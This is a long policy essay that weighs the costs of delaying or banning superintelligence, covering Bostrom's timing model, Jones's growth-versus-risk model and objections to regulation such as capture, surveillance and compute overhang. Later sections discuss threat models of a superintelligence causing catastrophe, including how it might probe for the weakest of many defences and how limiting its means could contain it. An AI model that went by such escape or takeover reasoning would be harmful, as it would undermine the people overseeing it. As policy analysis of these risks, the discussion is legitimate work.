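About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion alive. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived. A year's delay then costs 62 million lives. If safety research during that year lowers the chance of extinction by *d*, the delay saves 8.2 billion × *d* lives on average. The two are equal when

*d* = 62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76%.

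So the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If superintelligence has only a 20% chance of ending death, the expected loss from the delay falls to 12.4 million lives, and a reduction of 0.15 points is enough. Even if superintelligence were certain to end death, an audit that delayed everything by four weeks would only have to lower the risk by 0.06 points.

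Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the break-even point, because extinction would also take away the survivors' chance of a longer life. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence might extend that to 1,400. At a 20% chance of success, someone who dies during the delay loses 280 expected years, and someone who dies in an extinction loses 312. The break-even point is then 0.76 × 280/312, or about 0.68 points.

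| What superintelligence would do | Break-even if certain | Break-even if 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Extend remaining life to 1,400 years | 0.76 points | 0.68 points |
| Add 20 years to each life | 0.25 points | 0.07 points |

For someone who counts years, doubts that the benefit would be enormous therefore matter much more than doubts that it will arrive, which make little difference.

Whether a delay breaks even depends on how high the risk is and how fast it falls. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 20%, the first year removes 2 percentage points, which easily justifies waiting. By the eleventh year the gain is only 0.7 points, so on the generous assumption the wait should end after about ten years. If the risk starts at 1%, the first year removes only 0.1 points, and waiting is hard to justify unless the benefits being delayed are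 modest.

### Bostrom's timing model

Nick Bostrom has worked out the argument in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares it instead to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without it.

He takes the 40 years above as people's average remaining life. He then assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, and *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

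(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

so whenever *p* is below 97%. If superintelligence would extend life only to 60 more years, the limit drops to 33%.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also lets safety research lower the risk while the world waits. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
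|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% of what remains | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If the risk falls very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it falls fast, a short delay is enough.

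The table gives eight months for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, whereas the earlier calculation gave about ten years. The difference comes from the death rate. Bostrom gives everybody the same constant chance of dying, and to get an average of 40 years of remaining life he has to set it at 2.5% a year. That would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most deaths come late in life, which means far fewer of the people now alive would die in the first years of a delay.

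His assumptions imply that the world should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *k* the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 here). With *m*₀ at 2.5%, the launch point is a risk of 19%, which takes eight months to reach from 20%. With *m*₀ at the actual 0.76%, it is 6%, which takes about 11 years. The true answer is probably somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But the model makes short delays look much more expensive than they are.

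If people care 3% less about each further year into the future, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years, since most of the 1,400 years lie far off. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch immediately.

In a later version, Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up once there is a finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for the next year, then slowly. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause after AGI exists is about nine months. If it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the rates are guesses, and the advice works only if somebody can still pause once AGI exists. Bostrom puts the leading developer's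 lead at a few months.

He is careful about what follows, and writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. His two versions of the text also differ in confidence. The working paper calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the version on an online forum calls it "plausible", which fits the model better. Some of this caution is easily lost. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, introduces the paper with the line that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic.)

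### The weight of future people

The timing model counts only people who already exist. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts everyone who might ever live and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the stars in the local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people at a time, so every second's delay in settling them forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Extinction would forgo far more, because the stars will last for billions of years. If the usable future is *T* years long, a delay of *T*/100 years loses as many potential lives, on average, as one percentage point of extinction risk. If *T* is a billion, avoiding one percentage point of risk would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

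The two papers are consistent. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first, and would put more emphasis on speed.

An estimate can include some future people without counting 10²³ of them. At today's birth rate, about 82 billion people will be born over the next 600 years or so, ten times the number now alive. If each of them counts for a tenth as much as a living person, extinction is twice as bad as when only the living count, and the break-even point for a year's delay falls from 0.76 to 0.38 points. If each counts as much as a living person, it falls to 0.07.

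A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. The objection is strong, since most people are glad their ancestors didn't. Another reader replies that people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cites a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. The study is evidence about what people value, but giving even a low weight to distant descendants is enough to change the answer.

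### Growth against survival

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that would be worth. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of ending humanity. (He says that his risk figures are made up.) Society should continue as long as

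value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly extinction risk.

A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is roughly 6. The right side is 10%/1% = 10, which is larger, so it makes sense to start. As people get richer, the left side rises, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra consumption.

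The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A common assumption is that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The left side then reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about a third. Jones also tries a faster decline, in which well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. The left side is then 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 at *c* = 1.57, so society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is 5, and society should stop at once under either assumption.

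With the faster decline in the value of extra income, well-being can never exceed 7, and it is already 6. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. This limit fits an average American better than a very poor person, for whom extra income is worth far more, and Jones notes that poor people would reasonably accept bigger gambles.

Jones's answer changes if AI also cuts mortality. Longer lives and extinction are both measured in years of life, so the declining value of extra consumption no longer limits the benefit. For example, if AI doubled everyone's remaining years, it would raise life expectancy as long as the extinction risk was below 50%. Jones finds that such gains can make large risks bearable, so the case for haste depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

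In the simple model in *The AI Dilemma*, society cannot make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024) adds pauses to the model. His original code had an error, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

### What narrower AI could do

Much of the medical benefit may not need superintelligence. AI already predicts how proteins fold, and a ban on superintelligence alone would not affect such tools. Even MIRI's draft treaty would allow AI for medical diagnosis. If narrower AI could prevent half the deaths that superintelligence would, the break-even point would halve.

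Bostrom accepts the principle, writing that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because those 50 years would carry less risk of death than ten years do now. He models the progress of safety research in several phases but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

He doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. The same obstacles would slow a superintelligence's cures, yet in his model mortality drops at launch. He therefore overstates how much extinction risk is worth accepting, because many people would die before the cures reached them. Delay would still do nearly as much harm, however, because if cures take ten years to spread, starting a year later means they arrive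 a year later.

The reply that narrower AI could still provide the medical benefits is weaker as a defense of a pause at 10²⁵ training operations, because such a pause would also stop new general-purpose models that medical researchers could have used.

### Speculative benefits

Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could stop ageing. The 0.07% in Bostrom's calculation is a real death rate, but it is a guess that medicine could keep a 90-year-old's risk of death that low for centuries. Opponents of regulation who consider estimates of extinction too speculative to guide policy can't consistently rely on an estimate of a 1,400-year life.

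Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances in which it could greatly raise living standards. For example, a system that could redesign human biology could probably also design a plague. So the more powerful someone expects AI to become, the higher their estimates of both the benefits and the danger should be.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence is valuable at all. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. This is a fair warning about species survival, but the argument against delay is mostly about how long individuals live. By that measure intelligence has been valuable, since Klotz also reports that human lifespans have risen from roughly 30 years to over 70.

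### Consent

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching a superintelligence to surgery. But a surgeon asks for consent and endangers only the patient, while a company that launched a superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who had refused. One reader, commenting on the paper, complains that the comparison leaves no place for the patient's preferences. Bostrom replies that working out the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of his paper, but anyone who uses it to oppose a ban still has to explain why a few developers may choose for everyone else.

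People of different ages would also disagree about delay. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, so on the generous assumption a year's delay is in her interest only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, 0.07 points is enough. A delay that lowered the risk by 1 point would therefore be in his interest but not hers, although she might still favour it for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off, many of whom are old, sick or poor, would favour an earlier launch.

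Opponents of delay can answer that people who die during a delay haven't consented to it either. They have a point, but most people see a moral difference between killing someone and failing to invent a cure in time. That difference also makes Andreessen's word "murder" hard to defend. A government that delays a risky drug isn't murdering patients, even if the delay is a serious mistake.

### Permanent and conditional bans

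The argument is strongest against a permanent ban, which gives up the benefits forever. Bostrom's choice between now and never applies directly to such a ban. For someone who counts only people now alive, the ban is justified only if the risk is above 97%, or above 33% with the smaller benefit. Concern for future people supports a permanent ban less than it supports a delay, because a permanent ban would deny them the cures too. Few campaigners seem to want a permanent ban. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty without a time limit, appear to favour building superintelligence eventually.

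A conditional ban delays superintelligence only until its conditions are met, and it can do what Bostrom's own model requires when the risk is high. In one version of the model, developers test the system repeatedly, launch it if the results are good and keep working on it if they are bad. A conditional ban could work the same way, with outsiders judging the results.

The argument's force against a conditional ban depends on how strict the conditions are. Suppose again that the risk falls by a tenth each year, and scientists refuse to call superintelligence safe until the risk has dropped from 7% to 1%. That takes another 18 years or so. On the generous assumption, about 1.1 billion people would die in that time, while the lower risk would save about 490 million lives on average. For people now alive, the extra wait would then do more harm than good. It would be worthwhile if the 82 billion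 people of the next six centuries count for a quarter as much as the living, or if the medical benefits turn out to be small.

A conditional ban could also become permanent by accident. Bostrom describes how officials might decide each year not to lift the ban yet, especially if they are healthy enough to wait. The Statement on Superintelligence is open to this danger because it doesn't specify who would judge the evidence. Legislators could reduce the danger by naming a body to do so and by making the ban expire every few years unless they voted to renew it.

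## The argument that regulation would do harm

Delay does harm even when a rule works as planned. A different objection is that rules could leave people less free, or even less safe, than having no rules. Someone can raise this objection while fully accepting that superintelligence is dangerous. In the inequality *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, a loss of freedom adds to *C*, the burden a rule imposes. A rule that backfires makes *r*, the share of the risk it removes, negative.

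### Concentrated power

Dean Ball worries about how a conditional ban would end. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep the ban until scientists agree that the work will be safe, and in Shapira's podcast debate Ball explained where he thinks this leads:

1. Theory alone can't show whether a superintelligence is safe. Researchers have to build at least large parts of one and study it in a constrained setting.
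2. Under a ban, only a "specially sanctioned group" may do that.
3. The group therefore has a monopoly, and may be a "global governmental cartel".
4. Such a monopoly could be dangerous too.

Mowshowitz describes the replies Ball received in an earlier online exchange. The writer Scott Alexander questioned whether a ban had to take this form and asked why the result would be worse than doing nothing. Another critic pointed out that governments ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. In the debate, Tegmark gave the example of nuclear power, where any company may build its own design once it has shown that it expects a meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

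The history of nuclear regulation partly supports the critics. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union refused, and countries eventually set up an agency that inspects reactors but doesn't own them. But nuclear weapons stayed in the hands of a few governments, so power remained very unequal even though regulation didn't create a cartel.

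Ball's fear has some basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, lists a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions. The drafters reply that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That is a good reply if one company wins the race. But if several companies stay within months of one another, as they are now, power would be less concentrated without the treaty than under a single world project.

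The objection therefore applies to one way of ending a ban. A law could instead license several independent projects once its conditions were met, though each extra project would add to the risk of an accident. Audits and reporting duties do not create a monopoly. Nobody has set up a body like the one Ball describes, so both sides are arguing from analogy.

### Surveillance and emergency powers

MIRI's proposed agreement would centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers, and MIRI concedes that governments could abuse parts of it. A machine learning researcher in a free country would have to answer inspectors' questions, avoid certain topics, and work among colleagues whom the state rewards for reporting violations. Much of the forbidden work would consist of mathematics and code. An American appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source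 code, so a ban on research might not survive in court.

The drafters reply that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They would limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control among several countries.

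These precedents show that such powers are possible, but they aren't reassuring. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress made it easier for investigators to obtain business records relevant to terrorism. The National Security Agency used this power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and the public learned of it only in 2013. The power had an expiry date, but Congress kept renewing it and did not end the bulk collection until 2015.

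An essay in New Humanist warns that fear of superintelligence could push democracies towards emergency powers in the same way. It recommends that lawmakers debate new laws in public, leave them open to challenge, limit their scope and make them reversible. The European Union's AI Act does well by these standards except on reversibility, because it requires periodic reviews but has no firm expiry date. The phone records case suggests that an expiry date helps only if legislators know what they are renewing.

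The draft treaty's ban on research also means watching thousands of specialists, so that inspectors never have to monitor everyone's home computers. That is a much smaller intrusion, but if the ban began to fail, governments would be tempted to watch more people.

The evidence that governments stretch emergency powers is strong, though little of it concerns AI. The American government's order in June 2026 that cut off all foreign nationals from two Claude models is a mild example, since it excluded people by nationality and not by anything they had done. The objection counts heavily against a decades-long worldwide ban on research. It counts for little against audits of a few large companies, because inspectors in a data centre learn about the company's computers, not about citizens' private lives. (They would need strict limits on access to users' conversations.)

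### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. In AI, critics usually accuse large developers of backing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A $2 million audit takes 0.01% of annual revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% at one that earns $10 million. Developers of open-weight models may be unable to comply with a shutdown requirement however much they spend, because nobody can switch off a model that other people have copied.

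Critics made both complaints about earlier Californian proposals. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, claimed in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would give the largest companies an unfair advantage. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that startups called a required kill switch a potential "de facto ban on open-source AI development".

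The two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 are a useful test of the accusation. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). At first sight, OpenAI's position fits the accusation.

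But neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. The duties fall on the auditors, who must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not assess their own earlier work. A small developer can ignore both laws, so they don't shut out small rivals. The industry also didn't agree on the laws. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California's standards would clash with national and international ones.

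The history of SB 813 suggests another kind of capture, in which the rules become too weak. The 2025 version would have shielded developers from lawsuits over injuries and property damage if a private body had certified their models. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Consumer lawyers and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, which gives a slight advantage to companies that can afford one. In August 2026, legislators also removed a proposed state safety commission and minimum safety standards. BSA welcomed these changes in a letter, though that doesn't prove its lobbying caused them.

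SB 53, the milder law on catastrophic risks that California passed in 2025, also divided the industry. Anthropic supported it, while Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee also reports that the bill's maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million. But a law can protect small companies, as SB 53 does by applying its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

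Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that AI executives endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation when they signed the White House accord. If large companies can get weak rules as easily as burdensome ones, the danger of regulatory capture is no reason to prefer self-regulation, because self-regulation gives them the most control.

Ball also fears capture by people outside the AI industry. He expects workers whose jobs AI threatens to use any general AI regulator as a "cudgel", for example by having it refuse approval to models that would eliminate jobs. Californian unions have already won a milder measure without such a regulator. A law sponsored by a union federation, which Newsom signed on 30 September, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline workers. The law was an open attempt to protect workers,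 but a regulator with a remit covering all uses of AI would give such groups another place to press their demands. Limiting the remit to catastrophic harm would reduce the problem.

Regulatory capture is the best documented of these harms, and broad licensing is the policy most vulnerable to it. Under the Sanders bill, a department would charter every company that builds or sells advanced AI, and that department would be an obvious target for capture. A training pause at 10²⁵ operations could also unintentionally protect the leading companies if they could keep selling the models they had already trained, because newcomers could not train anything to match them.

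### Piled-up chips and secret projects

Some opponents think a pause would let danger build up instead of reducing it. While training was paused, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas, and companies could use them all at once when the pause ended.

Suppose a pause lasts two years, the number of chips doubles each year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. The largest training run could then grow, in effect, by a factor of

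(2 × 3)² = 36

on the day the pause ended. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same point after two years, but they would probably have built a model with a sixfold increase on the way. So the pile-up doesn't make the most powerful model arrive any earlier. It removes the intermediate models, whose failures might have served as a warning.

The jump would probably be less than 36-fold. Companies that couldn't train larger models would buy fewer chips, and researchers would have trouble testing ideas that show their value only at scale. If the yearly factors fell to 1.2 for chips and 1.5 for algorithms, the jump would be about threefold.

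Nuclear testing provides a precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. Its scientists had kept designing weapons during the halt, which fits the argument. But the failure of that halt didn't prevent a better one. Two years later, the three countries signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

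MIRI's drafters acknowledge a similar weakness in their own plan. Their agreement leaves AI chips in existence, so a country that abandoned it might build a superintelligence before others could intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters keep the chips so that people can still use existing AI, and rely instead on inspections and enforcement.

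The pile-up argument is strongest against a short pause that lets chip production and research continue. Sanders's moratorium on new data centres seems cruder, but it would reduce the pile-up by limiting the computers available when training resumed. Legislators could also end a pause gradually, by tripling the limit every six months. The argument doesn't apply to a duty to report accidents, because reporting doesn't halt development.

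A related worry is that banned work would continue in secret. After the 1963 test ban treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing nuclear weapons underground, carrying out more than a thousand tests. The treaty still achieved much of its purpose, because underground tests released far less radioactive fallout. Moving AI work into secret laboratories would instead make it more dangerous, since fewer outsiders could notice a mistake.

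Military exemptions make this more likely. According to the essay in New Humanist, when the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues complained that AI regulation often excluded military systems. If a ban had the same gap, armed forces could hire the researchers that companies had laid off. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can expand secret work after signing a treaty, but it doesn't show that the treaty caused the expansion. Nobody has yet banned frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence of how much work would move.

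### The climb to Armageddon

Even successful safety measures might make things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones. The three philosophers apply this to AI:

1. A safety failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
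2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So they shouldn't provide safety measures.

Suppose that AI gains one unit of power a year and has a 20% chance of failing each year. The first failure then comes after five years on average. A safety measure that halves the yearly chance delays the first failure to ten years on average. If the damage grows with the square of AI's power, the measure also raises the expected damage of the first failure from 45 units to 190.

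The first premise holds only if the yearly chance of failure stays high enough. Any constant chance eventually makes failure almost certain. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of a failure ever happening is only about 19%.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so fast. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets increasingly hard to achieve, while causing destruction takes no precision. Even if safety usually kept ahead of danger, one lapse could be catastrophic. These are sensible reasons for pessimism, but they don't show that failure is certain. Airliners grew much larger over the past half century while fatal accidents per flight fell by more than 90%. However, no airliner could threaten humanity, so the comparison is of limited reassurance.

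The argument also focuses on the first disaster, although total harm matters more. The philosophers discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If nothing can save the town and city, saving the village is plainly right, even though it makes the first attack bigger. The philosophers reply that AI may be different, because an early, smaller disaster might lead people to prevent the later ones.

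There is some evidence for the third premise. OpenAI tied the end of its September pause to better safeguards, which would let it train a more powerful model. The accidents of 2026 also led companies to pause, even though they came nowhere near causing 10,000 deaths, so people can learn from early failures.

But this premise assumes that nothing else limits the growth of AI's power. If a law capped that power, safety measures would make failure less likely without making it worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument might lead to a ban on some kinds of research or to limits on hardware. It is therefore a poor argument against a ban on superintelligence. It is a more serious objection to audits and licensing schemes that approve one more powerful model after another, and their supporters have to explain when the approvals would stop.

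### Resilience instead of restriction

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restricting access to AI makes society brittle, because everyone then depends on a few companies. If all banks used one of three licensed models, for example, a single flaw could affect a third of them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. They call this resilience "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks", and it includes protecting software, screening orders for genetic material and keeping power and knowledge spread among many organisations.

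Restrictions also hinder defenders. When OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, most of the people who protect hospitals' and power companies' computers couldn't use those abilities to find weaknesses. But wider access would have helped attackers too, so its benefit depends on whether defenders could fix the weaknesses faster than attackers could exploit them.

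*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) makes a bolder case for resilience. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, points out that an intelligence can do harm only through something else, such as weapons, laboratories or words. Stalin could kill a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and he couldn't have done so in Switzerland. Sotos wants to give any superintelligence as few means of doing harm as Stalin would have had there. Even a superintelligence that devised a perfect plan within minutes might have to wait for billions of doses of a virus, and people could use that time to stop it.

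He also tries to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add. If *N* people are able to end civilisation and each has a yearly probability *P* of doing so, the median time that civilisation lasts is

ln 0.5 / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)).

If 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 50% after 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one biologist would shorten that time by 28 days.

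The argument depends mostly on that assumption. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance each year of ending civilisation. Adding it to the 3,000 biologists in his formula cuts civilisation's median survival time from 231 years to about 13. He replies that a world with 50,000 people able to end civilisation would be about as dangerous, is more likely, and would come sooner. He may be right, but that is a reason to guard against both dangers.

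MIRI's drafters doubt that defences could keep up with attacks. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may take few resources to carry out and be almost impossible to defend against. Attackers could have the advantage for a while even where defence would eventually win, as it might in computer security. A superintelligence could also look for the weakest point. If it had 100 independent ways to attack and each defence worked 99% of the time, the chance that every defence held would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

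Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence and plan only for AI that people can control, so they don't claim that resilience would stop a superintelligence. There is good evidence that resilience works against ordinary threats, since backups and software repairs already limit the damage from hacking. Nobody has evidence that it would work against a superintelligence, though physical barriers might at least slow one down.

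The argument is strongest against rules that keep ordinary AI from defenders, such as a broad pause or strict limits on open-weight models. It is weak against a ban on superintelligence alone, because a government can impose that ban and still protect its water supply and screen orders for genetic material. A government that expected the ban to fail one day would have even more reason to take these precautions.
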